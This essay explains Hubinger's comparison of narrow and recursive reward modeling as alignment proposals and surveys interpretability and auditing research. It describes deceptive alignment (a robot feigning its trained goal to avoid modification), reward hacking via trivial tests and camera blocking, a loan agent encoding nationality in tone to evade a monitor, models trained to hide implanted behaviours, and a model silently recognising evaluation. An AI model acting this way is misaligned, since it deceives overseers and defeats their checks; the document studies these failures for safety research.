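# Narrow and recursive reward modeling in Hubinger's overview of 11 proposals for safe advanced AI

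## What was Hubinger comparing, and what is reward modeling?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Developers shape a machine learning system's behaviour indirectly, by choosing an objective, usually a number to raise or lower, and running a training process that adjusts the system to improve that number. The objective may poorly represent what people want. Reward modeling is one attempt at a better objective. One model learns from human feedback what to reward, and another system, the agent, trains to earn that reward.

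Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) compares two versions of reward modeling with nine other plans. Hubinger was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. He posted the overview in May on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, and a paper version appeared on the preprint server arXiv in December.

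### The overview and its four criteria

Hubinger criticised the existing literature for mostly discussing how to choose a good objective, neglecting whether a trained system would actually pursue it, and rarely comparing plans. His eleven proposals therefore pair a way of producing the objective with a way of checking or shaping the trained system, and most of their titles name both parts. Proposal 7, "Narrow reward modeling + transparency tools", limits an agent to one domain while people inspect its internals. In proposal 8, "Recursive reward modeling + relaxed adversarial training", agents trained earlier help people judge later ones, and training penalises dangerous behaviour that an overseer predicts.

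The list covers only plans for building advanced AI directly through machine learning, so it excludes an international agreement not to build it. Hubinger numbered the entries for ease of teaching, not by importance, and told readers to treat each one as "a particular version of the approach that I selected for analysis", which its proponents might not endorse. For example, DeepMind researchers had made human feedback on an agent's internal reasoning optional in their proposal for recursive reward modeling, whereas Hubinger made such oversight part of the design.

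Hubinger assesses the proposals in words, without scores or a ranking, and most of his verdicts are conditional. For instance, he says one plan should be affordable to train if the main economic uses of advanced AI turn out to be thinking tasks such as decision-making, but may not be if they require fine motor control. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals*, he said that every proposal on the list had strong arguments in its favour. He was probably most optimistic, he said, about a form of amplification, the approach he worked on most and the main rival to recursive reward modeling. This is a personal leaning, not a finding of the overview, but it is relevant to his comparison of the two.

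An objective is **outer aligned** if we would want a model that fully pursued it. The standard example of failure is a system whose objective is to maximize the number of paperclips it makes, which gives it no reason to leave other things alone. Because the definition assumes full pursuit, Hubinger often assesses outer alignment by working out the theoretical limit of a training method, which can assume infinite data and is never reached in real training.

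**Inner alignment** is about whether training produces a model that pursues the training objective. Training changes a model in whatever direction improves its score on sampled cases, and models with many different goals can score well. The Future of Life Institute interview illustrates this with an example in which a green arrow marks the exit of every training maze. A model that heads for exits and a model that heads for green arrows will earn identical scores, and they will behave differently only if the arrow is moved away from the exit.

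The two remaining criteria exist because a plan can be safe but useless. Hubinger points out that doing nothing carries no direct risk, but it also doesn't change what would have happened anyway. **Training competitiveness** is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing that lead. A team one year ahead of its rivals would lose its lead if the method needed two extra years of human labelling. **Performance competitiveness** is whether the finished system could do the work people want advanced AI for. One of the eleven proposals, STEM AI, would train a model purely on science, engineering and mathematics so that it never learns to model people. Such a system might help cure major illnesses, but it could not help researchers align the next AI system, because that work involves thinking about humans.

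### How reward modeling works

The version of reward modeling in the overview comes from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written mostly at DeepMind. Its setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and learns to collect more of it. In an Atari game, the score can serve as the reward, but answering emails, one of the everyday tasks the agenda mentions, has no score. The person who wants the emails answered would struggle to write a formula for how good a reply is, though she could probably recognise a good reply.

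So the system learns the scoring from her. Take an invented case, an agent that drafts replies for the manager of a small hotel.

1. *The agent acts.* A guest asks whether she can have her room at noon. The agent drafts two replies, one promising the room at noon and one explaining that rooms are ready from three and offering to store her luggage.
2. *The human gives feedback.* The manager marks the second draft as better, because the hotel cannot promise noon. Comparisons like this are only one form of feedback. Researchers have also used demonstrations and examples of the desired end state.
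3. *The reward model updates.* The reward model is a learned model that scores behaviour as the manager is likely to score it. Training adjusts it until the second draft outscores the first. If it generalises well, other replies that make false promises will now score low too.
4. *The agent trains on the predicted reward.* It drafts thousands of replies that the manager never reads. The reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds more frequent.
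5. *The loop continues.* The agent now writes differently, so the manager looks at a fresh sample. Perhaps the replies avoid false promises by promising nothing at all. She marks those down, and the reward model updates again.

In practice both kinds of training run at the same time. Leike and colleagues cite early experiments in which agents learned to exploit a reward model after researchers stopped updating it.

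They describe the design as separating *what* to achieve, which the reward model learns, from *how* to achieve it, which the agent learns. This saves labour, since reinforcement learning can need weeks of play to master one Atari game and nobody could comment on every move. It also lets developers switch to a stronger agent when one becomes available. The human doesn't have to work out which earlier actions brought about a result, a problem called credit assignment. The manager can report that an exchange with a guest ended well without knowing which sentence was responsible. An agent that learns from outcomes can also find methods its teacher would never have demonstrated. The agenda's example of a good surprise is move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in a match it won, and which no human would have recommended.

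This approach rests on two assumptions. The first is that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues argue that most humans learn what others want, and that machine learning can already handle concepts nobody can define precisely, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, given enough labelled examples. They grant that learned models do badly on unfamiliar inputs and on inputs designed to fool them, but regard this as compatible with the assumption. The analogy with cats and dogs probably makes reward modeling look easier than it is, because another system is always optimising the reward model's inputs for a high score, which is not usually true of a photo classifier's inputs.

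The other assumption is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Computer science has a formal counterpart in problems such as finding a round trip on a map that visits every town exactly once. Known methods can take exponentially long to find such a trip, but checking a proposed one is quick. Most computer scientists believe this gap between finding and checking is real (the conjecture that P and NP differ), and Leike and colleagues count that belief as support for the assumption. The support is by analogy, because the hotel manager has no procedure guaranteed to catch a bad email.

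They make an exception for bare yes-or-no answers, which may be no easier to judge than to produce, although judging becomes easier than answering again if the user demands an explanation and judges that. For some other tasks, a person cannot judge the outcome unaided, such as whether a folded protein or the release of a new gene into an ecosystem is good. Recursive reward modeling is meant for such tasks.

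Leike and colleagues claim that, if their assumptions hold, the right reward function should remove every problem that comes from giving an agent the wrong incentives. They give a short proof that such a function exists. Let *H* be the set of histories, meaning records of actions and observations, that count as aligned behaviour. If *H* is not empty, consider a reward function that gives the agent a reward every few steps if and only if its history belongs to *H*. Any policy that is optimal for this reward function will produce behaviour from *H* with probability 1. The proof does not show that a reward model can represent the function, learn it from a practical amount of feedback and apply it correctly to new situations, or that the agent will come close to the optimum. Leike and colleagues acknowledge these limits and present the whole agenda as a set of research questions, with no guarantee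 of success. They also leave aside whose preferences should count, and consider one agent with one user.

Leike and colleagues write that if we understand the reward function, we know what the agent is optimising for. On Hubinger's view, which separates outer from inner alignment, we know only what the agent was *selected* on. Leike and colleagues' agenda allows for a gap between the reward and the agent's behaviour, but the causes it lists are mostly failures of learning, such as too little exploration or training that stalls. Hubinger worries more about an agent that has learned very well and earns its reward for the wrong reason.

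### Deception, myopia and amplification

Hubinger and four co-authors introduced the term **deceptive alignment** for the worst form of this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because it expects that doing so will help it pursue a different goal later. Their toy example is a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. The task runs five times, and developers can modify the robot after either of the first two runs, but not later. If the robot goes to B on the first run, the developers replace its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, they leave it unmodified and it can reach B on the remaining three.

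The robot has a reason to pretend only if its goal extends past the next modification, it has some idea of what its training rewards, and it expects the threat of modification to end.

During training, such a robot looks exactly like one whose goal is to reach A. This is the reason for the interest in **transparency tools**, which are methods for reading what a neural network represents and computes internally. Hubinger does not commit to particular tools, and many of his verdicts depend on how good the tools turn out to be.

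He also hopes to check for **myopia**, a simpler property that would rule deception out. A myopic agent cares only about the present step, or only about the present episode (one complete run of a task), and not about later consequences. For the hotel agent, a step might be one reply and an episode the whole exchange with one guest. An agent that is myopic per episode could accept a slightly worse first reply to make the exchange end better, but it would not make the exchange worse to benefit the next guest's. It would have no goal that extends past the next modification, and so no apparent motive to deceive.

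A later forum post, *Open Problems with Myopia*, complicates this idea. If a button gives an agent a reward of 1 now but takes away 10 in the next episode, a myopic agent should press it. But the agent might reason that its predecessor thinks exactly as it does. If they all press, each ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, and if they all refrain, each gets 0, so even an agent that cares only about its own episode might not press. The post acknowledges that nobody has yet precisely defined myopic thinking, and that short-sighted training need not produce it. Myopic training is easier to specify. *MONA*, for example, describes a method that combines short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted reward.

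In amplification, **Amp(M)** stands for a human answering a question or judging behaviour with the help of a model M. To decide whether to open a restaurant, the hotel manager might ask M smaller questions about rent and staffing, then combine the answers. In **imitative amplification**, developers repeatedly train M to imitate Amp(M). M learns to give on its own the answers that the manager reached with its help, and the manager can then use the improved M on harder questions.

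With unlimited data, model size and training time, this process would arrive at **HCH**, or "Humans Consulting HCH", the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's name for an enormous tree of humans consulting humans. Hubinger finds HCH comparatively easy to reason about because it consists entirely of people. **Approval-based amplification** instead trains M to produce whatever Amp(M) approves of. The manager only has to judge answers, which is usually easier than writing them. But the tree in its theoretical limit also has approval-seeking models between the people, and those models may win approval with answers that are convincing and wrong.

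## How would narrow reward modeling with transparency tools work, and can people inspect well enough?

Proposal 7 limits reward modeling to one task and adds two safeguards. The agent stops when a situation is too different from its training, and a person examines the internals of both the agent and the reward model.

Developers begin by training a reward model and an agent together on a single problem, domain or environment. For the hotel, that is correspondence with guests. They also train the agent to recognise inputs that differ too much from its training data (out-of-distribution detection) and to halt when it meets one. If the agent trained on questions about rooms and luggage, and a guest writes that she can smell gas in the corridor, the agent should draft nothing and leave the message to the manager.

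Halting makes the reward model's task much smaller. Hubinger requires the reward model to be correct only where the agent believes the situation is familiar, rather than for every possible reply to every possible message. A reward model that was never trained on messages about gas leaks might give a high score to a cheerful note about checkout times, but this does no harm if the agent stops first. The remaining danger is a message that the agent takes to be familiar and the reward model gets wrong, such as a routine-looking question about the lift from a guest who cannot use the stairs. Halting is also a trained behaviour, so it can fail on strange inputs. And it helps only where stopping is safe, as it is when drafting an email but may not be when driving on a motorway.

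The manager then gives feedback on the reward model's internals as well as on the emails. If a transparency tool reveals that the reward model gives credit for length, she can correct that directly, whereas she might need many comparisons to notice it from the scores. Developers inspect the agent in the same way. If they find something bad before deployment, they throw the model away and start over. Hubinger calls this a "mulligan", a golfing term for a free second try that he borrows from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah.

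They can use inspection as a final test or feed its results back into training. Hubinger discusses the risks of both under other plans on the list, and they apply here too. By the time of a final test, the agent may already be deceptive and hiding it. He thinks such a test could plausibly catch an agent with a stand-in goal, like the maze-runner that heads for green arrows, but he doubts that it would catch a deceptive one. Feeding the results into training could steer the agent away from deception before it starts. But training favours whatever passes the inspection, and a model can pass by becoming harder to read. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found something comparable in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Most of the methods they tested for making language models forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it.

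### Hubinger's verdicts

Hubinger finds it very hard to say whether proposal 7 is outer aligned. The theoretical limit of its training is hard to work out because the human manager, the reward model and the agent keep changing one another. That limit depends on how good the manager's feedback is, how hard it is to learn which situations are familiar, whether the reward model develops a goal of its own, and whether the agent can trick the manager into thinking it is doing well.

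For Hubinger, inner alignment in proposal 7 depends on how well a human can inspect the models. The human must use transparency tools to prevent deceptive or catastrophic behaviour in two systems, without a model's help. In relaxed adversarial training, which proposal 8 uses, a trained model helps the overseer look for dangerous behaviour. Hubinger suggests making inspection easier in proposal 7 by checking for simpler properties that would rule out the worst cases.

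For the reward model, he suggests verifying that it performs no optimisation, meaning that it does not search for ways to bring something about. A model that only predicts the manager's opinion has no goal to hide. The idea comes from microscope AI, another plan on his list, in which people study what a predictive model has learned and never let it act. Hubinger concedes there that nobody knows whether modelling and optimising can be cleanly separated. A model that can answer "what is the best action for this agent in this state?" probably has to run some kind of search. The same could easily be true of the hotel's reward model. To predict whether the manager will approve a plan for rehousing six guests after a burst pipe, it may have to work out what a good plan would be. Finding some optimisation in the reward model would therefore not necessarily indicate a problem.

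Hubinger suggests verifying that the agent is myopic. An agent that is myopic per step suits only tasks where each step can be given its own reward, which he calls a potentially serious limitation. Requiring per-step myopia would also lose the help with credit assignment that reward modeling offers.

The alternative is to verify that the agent treats each episode myopically. Hubinger expects this to be potentially much harder, because caring about exactly one episode may be less natural for a model to learn. Inspection is also more delicate. Any sign of weighing later consequences is a warning sign in an agent that is supposed to care only about the present reply, but an agent that is supposed to care about the whole exchange should plan ahead, so the inspector has to establish that the planning stops when the exchange ends. An agent that also plans for the next guest might use the same internal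 mechanisms with a longer horizon.

On training competitiveness, Hubinger wrote in 2020 that it was quite uncertain which way of teaching vaguely defined tasks would be most competitive. The alternatives to reward modeling included imitation and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from watching someone act. He saw one major advantage in reward modeling, which is that it needs only feedback, and feedback may be more reliable and easier to obtain than demonstrations. The two methods can also be combined, since inverse reinforcement learning could supply a first reward model for human feedback to refine. Much of the uncertainty has since gone. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a learned reward model at its centre, as the standard training recipe for frontier language models. This supports the competitiveness of the reward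 modeling half of the proposal, but it doesn't show how much regular human inspection would add to the cost of training.

Performance competitiveness is the obvious weak point. Keeping the agent narrow reduces reliance on generalisation that might go badly wrong, but an agent that only answers guests' emails cannot do the accounts. Hubinger says the loss of competitiveness depends on whether truly general systems are feasible and economically necessary, and refers readers to Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler argues that many specialised AI services could together do the work that people expect from one general agent. If so, keeping agents narrow loses little competitiveness. General systems look more feasible now than they did in 2020. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes systems that browse the internet, write and run code, and collaborate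 with other agents on open-ended tasks. A developer of narrow agents would have to compete with these. Drexler's argument could still hold, because it concerns whether such generality is needed, but proponents of the narrow approach now have to show that it is commercially viable.

### What inspection can do now

In the comments on the original forum post, Hubinger told a reader that every proposal on the list needs some interpretability for inner alignment to work. The reader replied that "transparency tools" was a vague term, and that whoever defines success for such a tool can get it wrong, just as with a training objective. The objection was fair in 2020, but researchers have since built specific tools and tested some of them, with mixed results.

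Reward models should be the easier half to inspect. In the common design, a language model reads a request and a reply, and a final step turns its internal state into a score: *r* = *w* · *h* + *b*. Here *h* is the internal state, a list of several thousand numbers, *w* is a fixed list of weights and *b* is a constant. Because *h* is a sum of contributions from the model's components, the score can be split exactly into a share for each. Nadaf did this for two publicly available reward models, each with 64 components. In both models, the part of the last layer that processes each word separately was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs of answers, whether theitem being scored was helpfulness, safety or correctness, so an inspector would naturally look there first.

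Nadaf then tested what moved the score by swapping a component's activity between a better and a worse answer and running the rest of the model again. On a helpfulness example, the late components with the largest shares had almost no effect, and the earliest layers had the most. The rank correlation between share and effect, which would be 1 if the two agreed perfectly, averaged −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, because other pathways compensate when a late component changes. The swapping test used only one pair of answers per category. Swapping the first layers is also close to swapping the text itself, so a large effect there is unsurprising. Even so, an arithmetically exact account of the score failed to identify what the score depended on, and feedback based on it could have corrected the wrong thing. The swapping test is also slow, taking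 about half an hour per pair on a single high-end processor.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had more success with a known fault, reward models' tendency to prefer attractively formatted answers. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a large set of features. Only a few features are active at once, which makes each one easier to interpret.

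The researchers generated 500 pairs of answers with the same wording, one formatted and one plain, and looked for features that responded strongly and consistently to the formatting. They then set ten of these features to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer. Across six reward models, accuracy on the hardest part of a test for style bias rose by an average of 7.3 points, and overall performance was preserved. However, the autoencoders came from the underlying language model and represented the reward models well only in the first ten layers. Errors grew sharply in later layers, probably because training as a reward model had changed those layers most, which would also make them the layers an inspector would particularly want to read.

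Sun and colleagues also knew which bias they were looking for. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a more open search, which generated explanations for one reward model's preferences on 50 pairs of answers and filtered them with counterfactual tests. This left six suspected weaknesses, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Training on data built from them made three reward models more robust on two tests of bias. The scorecard proposed in *IR³* (2026) might be the most convenient format for the hotel manager. It breaks a reconstructed reward function into readable features, each with a weight showing whether it raises or lowers the score. Because this breakdown is also additive, Nadaf's warning about mistaking a contribution for a cause applies to it.

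Inspecting the agent is harder, because the inspector may not know what to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an auditor can find a hidden behaviour with different tools. They trained versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They implanted each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. This gave 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, succeeded if any of its ten final guesses named the behaviour.

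With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without touching the model's internals, by having a second model write many varied texts for the target to continue. Tools that read or altered internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training against confession. One of these tools, meant to make the target more honest, cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because the models then admitted to faults they did not have, which misled the auditor. In the hardest group, average success across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

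The auditor sometimes failed to use available evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder surfaced features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles. In another case, similar features helped the auditor find a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1.

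An experienced person, or a stronger AI auditor, might well do better than this. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours implanted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. The task was also easier than the one in proposal 7 because every model had something to find. Hubinger's checks require confidence that something is absent, such as any interest in what happens after the episode, and finding nothing is weak evidence of absence when searches miss known behaviours this often.

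Newer tools look better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a way to put a model's internal activity into words. One copy of a model describes an internal state in ordinary language, a second copy tries to reconstruct the state from that description alone, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, was a co-author. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. This is close to what an inspector worried about deceptive alignment would want to know, because a model that behaves well only during training needs some idea of when it is being trained. Auditing agents with the tool also outperformed the baselines on a benchmark with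 an intentionally misaligned model. But the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, and the researchers checked their findings by independent methods. Shone and Dunlap report that comparing single neurons in a model before and after further training can also help an auditor find hidden behaviour. Developers following proposal 7 could do this, as they would have the earlier versions.

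The need for such tools is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less from reading what it writes. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but now prioritises work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). These changes are probably sensible and may well produce better monitors. But verifying that a reward model performs no optimisation, or that an agent's planning stops at the end of an episode, seems to require something close to the full understanding that neither team now treats as its main goal.

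## How does recursive reward modeling work, and how does it compare with amplification?

Proposal 8 is meant for work that a person cannot judge alone. One example, from Leike and colleagues, is an agent that runs a series of experiments and writes a research paper about them. Writing an excellent paper takes expertise and hard work, but reviewers routinely assess papers, and a trained agent could help them.

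### Two rounds of assisted judgement

As an invented example, suppose the papers are about whether a new compound slows the growth of a bacterium. Developers first use ordinary reward modeling to train an agent, M0, to find the laboratory records relevant to a given claim. A person can judge without help whether M0 has found the right ones.

In the first round, M0 helps the person train M1, which reviews papers. M1 writes two reviews of the same paper, praising the graphs in one and objecting in the other that the treated dishes sat in a cooler incubator than the untreated ones, which alone would slow growth. M0 finds the temperature log, and the person sees that the objection is correct and marks the second review as better. A reward model learns from many such comparisons, and M1 trains to earn reward from that model.

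In the second round, M1 helps her train M2, which runs the experiments and writes the papers. M2 produces two papers. M1 reviews both and finds the incubator problem in one, so she prefers the other. She might never have spotted the problem herself, but M2's reward model gradually learns from such comparisons to score sound experiments above unsound ones.

The helper's task has to be simpler and narrower than that of the agent it helps to judge. Only the evaluation is divided into parts, so M1 does none of M2's research. The parts must together cover the whole evaluation. If the reviews cover method, clarity and novelty but nobody asks whether the experiment could release a dangerous strain, training may leave M2's behavior on safety unconstrained. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose a list of things to check and another could criticise its omissions. They leave open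 whether early helpers' mistakes would grow from round to round.

Hubinger describes the same procedure more compactly. A model M is trained to maximise the reward learned from the feedback of Amp(M), the human assisted by M. In the example, Amp(M0) judges M1 and Amp(M1) judges M2, so the two descriptions match if M0, M1 and M2 are one model at successive times. Leike and colleagues allow for this, and for training all the agents jointly, but they begin with separate agents. Hubinger's single model has to do more, since it must find records, write reviews and do research. Hubinger also requires oversight of the model's internals. Leike and colleagues had left this optional, partly because people may struggle to give such feedback on an agent they cannot interpret.

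### Is it a form of amplification?

Leike and colleagues wrote that recursive reward modeling can count as an instance of iterated amplification. But when a forum reader asked whether it was simply part of Paul Christiano's agenda, Jan Leike was not entirely sure. His team had understood amplification as something quite different, in which a model learns to imitate how experts break problems into parts and combine the results. He said people seemed to use the term so broadly that he could not tell what it excluded.

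Christiano answered that iterated amplification is a general framework with two repeating steps. The first makes an agent more capable, for instance by letting a person consult several copies of it. The second, distillation, trains an efficient agent from that stronger combination. Recursive reward modeling fits this description, he wrote, though he understood that Leike's team had arrived at it mostly independently. Debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, does not obviously fit. By Christiano's definition, Hubinger is right to relate recursive reward modeling to imitative and approval-based amplification. All three use Amp(M), but they differ in whether M learns to copy it, win its approval or earn a reward learned from its feedback.

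Leike and colleagues used an analogy with computational complexity to suggest how far the recursion could reach. NP is the class of problems for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly, such as finding a round trip through every town. Ordinary reward modeling resembles such a problem because the agent proposes a behaviour *x* and the human accepts or rejects it. The question is whether an acceptable *x* exists, written ∃*x* φ(*x*), where φ is the human's verdict and the quantifier ∃ means "there exists".

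With a helper, the question becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* φ(*x*, *y*), where ∀ means "for every". M2 proposes a paper *x*, M1 answers with an objection *y*, and the paper passes only if it survives every possible objection. Each further level of recursion adds another quantifier, alternating between ∃ and ∀. Computer scientists generally expect each alternation to make harder problems solvable, so a method with several levels should be able to solve problems beyond NP.

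Hubinger says that recursive reward modeling and approval-based amplification can reach NP, whereas debate with cross-examination can reach NEXP, a much larger class in which checking a solution may take exponentially long. This is consistent with the analogy if NP is a minimum. But he uses the comparison to suggest that debate might be more competitive, and for that purpose NP seems too small a class for a method with many levels. I would put little weight on either class in practice, because the comparison assumes agents that find the best possible paper or objection and a human who reaches the correct verdict once the objection is raised. Hubinger also says the practical difference between NP and NEXP might be minimal.

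### Penalising behaviour in situations nobody can construct

Recursive reward modeling rewards M2 for writing papers that Amp(M1) rates highly. It does not by itself prevent M2 from behaving well in training and badly later. Hubinger's earlier post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* explains why good behavior in training is weak reassurance. Unacceptable behavior here includes deception but not honest mistakes. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably for *n* training steps and will run for *m* steps after release, with the same unknown chance of behaving unacceptably at each step. If every value of that chance was equally plausible beforehand, the probability of at least one unacceptable act after release is *m*/(*m* + *n* + 1). For a million acceptable training steps followed by a million steps of use, that probability is about one half.

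A deceptive model could be worse, because it could wait for a signal that never appears in training. In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and training penalises the misbehaviour. But a model might misbehave only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a large number that nobody had factored when Hubinger wrote the overview. The adversary could not construct that input, but someone might publish the factors after the model's release.

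Christiano proposed relaxing the adversary's task so that it only has to *describe* a situation. In Hubinger's version, the overseer then makes two estimates and multiplies them:

penalty = *P*(the situation arises after release) × *P*(M behaves unacceptably, given that situation)

For M2, the adversary might describe a project whose funding depends on a positive result and whose experiments nobody will repeat. If the overseer thinks 2% of projects will be like this, and that M2 would invent data in 10% of them, the penalty is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. Training then pushes M2 to lower the penalty while still earning its reward. Amp(M) is both the adversary and the overseer who makes the estimates. Proposal 8 applies the penalty to the reward model as well as to the agent.

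Weighting by probability also deals with a weakness in Christiano's original version, which had to forbid descriptions such as "inputs that would make the agent want to kill everyone" because no model could be expected to behave well on those inputs. In Hubinger's version, such descriptions add little to the penalty if the overseer thinks the inputs are very unlikely.

Hubinger considers it most critical that developers can find a good model without too much difficulty and that this model is transparent enough for the overseer to verify. An overseer should be uncertain by default, so it penalizes any opaque model, whether good or bad. This makes it harder for a bad model to pass, but it also requires a good model to be readable without losing too much performance. If no method can achieve this, Hubinger sees little chance of the approach working. Current tools are far from achieving it, judging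 by the audits of Sheshadri and colleagues, where tools barely helped on the hardest models.

Oversight from the start of training is also hard. The aim is to steer a model away from deception before any deception begins, when the overseer only has to guard against the model overfitting to the check, not deliberately evading it. But a newly initialised network has nothing meaningful to inspect and cannot help with the inspection. Developers could start from an already capable model, but it may have acquired unwanted goals before oversight began, and the assistant in Amp(M) may share them. Hubinger proposes using an older, trusted version of M as the assistant and returning to the last good version when a problem appears. This helps once a version is both capable and trustworthy, but it does not explain how to get the first such version.

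### The verdicts and the limiting trees

The table sets Hubinger's verdicts on proposal 8 beside those on the two forms of amplification, each also combined with relaxed adversarial training.

| | Recursive reward modeling | Imitative amplification | Approval-based amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outer alignment** | Very open; the limit contains models that are hard to predict | Depends on HCH, which is easier to analyse | Hard to guarantee; models may game approval |
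| **Inner alignment** | Depends mostly on the oversight; per-step myopia checks may be impossible | Depends on the oversight; myopia checks are possible | Myopia checks are possible, but training rewards fooling the human |
| **Training competitiveness** | Needs only feedback and helps with credit assignment, but must work for a general model | Likely good for thinking tasks, poor for fine motor control | Needs only feedback, which may teach more than imitation |
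| **Performance competitiveness** | Could find ideas no person would have and learn long-term strategies | Depends on whether people can break hard tasks into easier ones | Could find new ideas, or convincing bad ones |

Hubinger judges each method's outer alignment and performance by considering its theoretical limit. For imitative amplification, the limit is HCH, which contains only people. We can ask how careful people would behave given particular instructions, and Hubinger thinks there is a good case that such a group would be safe.

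In the tree for approval-based amplification, each model maximises the approval of a human who consults the model before it. Recursive reward modeling gives a tree of the same shape, but each model is the product of a complete, ideal run of reward modeling. When Hubinger assessed proposal 7, he could not say what one such run would produce, and this tree involves many runs, some of which could contain deceptive optimisation.

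Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, questioned judging an objective by its optimal behaviour, because optimal behaviour on a real loss function can be strange in ways that may not matter. Arguably, he wrote, the optimal policy for *any* loss function is to hack it so that it always reports a perfect score. If so, every objective fails the test, including imitative amplification's. Hubinger defends the test on the grounds that an objective that remains good at the optimum is less likely to break as systems get better at pursuing it. This seems a reasonable argument for preferring objectives with a known, safe optimum, but a weaker one against recursive reward modeling. Not knowing what the limit would do is different from knowing that it would be dangerous, and real training may stop well short of it.

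Researchers also disagreed about whether approval-based methods are worse. According to one participant in an email discussion, Christiano and William Saunders thought that approval-based amplification could be outer aligned, though Saunders had not yet given a full argument. Christiano also thought that once the assisted human is far more capable than M could ever be, having M imitate her as closely as possible may give poor results unless closeness is defined in a fairly sophisticated way.

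Saunders argued that the contrast is less sharp than it looks, because a person in HCH can search through all possible answers for the one that will win the most approval. This brings back the danger Hubinger wanted to avoid. Hubinger replied that we can instruct people not to search this way. But another commenter pointed out that enough instructions would make any such tree safe, since people told to answer only simple arithmetic questions would be harmless, but they would also be useless. Hubinger accepted the point, and said that carefully instructed people were more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned. I think this considerably narrows the advantage of imitation. HCH is easier to analyse, but the restrictions that make it safe may also remove the abilities that would lead developers to choose one of the other methods.

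### Long-term reward and short-sighted agents

Approval-based amplification rewards one step at a time, while the recursive reward modeling in proposal 8 can reward M2 for the finished paper. This makes credit assignment easier and allows M2 to learn long-term strategies that approval of single steps would not encourage.

It also gives M2 a reason to plan, so developers may have to rely on the harder, per-episode check for myopia. Hubinger adds that if the models in the tree care about what happens beyond their own episodes, they could compete for control of the final output, making the system less safe and less useful.

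In *MONA*, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a way to keep some long-term competence without long-term optimisation. Their agent maximises only the reward for its current step, but that reward includes an overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be later, so the foresight comes from the overseer rather than from trial and error over whole episodes. They compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning under the same supervision.

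In one test, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only an already sorted list, ten times, and its program returned the list unchanged. The short-sighted agent earned less of the measured reward but wrote better code, according to tests it had not written.

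In another test, the model first summarised a loan application, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model then accepted or rejected the applicant based on its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The short-sighted agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher, although its penalties from the monitor stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to describe applicants of one nationality more negatively and to use the summary's tone when deciding.

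The third test used a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, but could get more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and did the intended task in 7.7%, while the short-sighted agent cheated in none and did the intended task in 99.9%.

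These results support Hubinger's concern about rewarding long-run results, and they show that short-sighted training can still produce a useful agent. They are less encouraging about the source of the agent's foresight. The 99.9% result relied on ideal approval, calculated from a policy that already did the task correctly. When Heath replaced this with learned approval, the best run still showed no cheating but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. His runs were very short, at most 3,072 training steps against about a million in the original, and most used a single random seed. The absence of cheating may also be weak evidence, because an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat.

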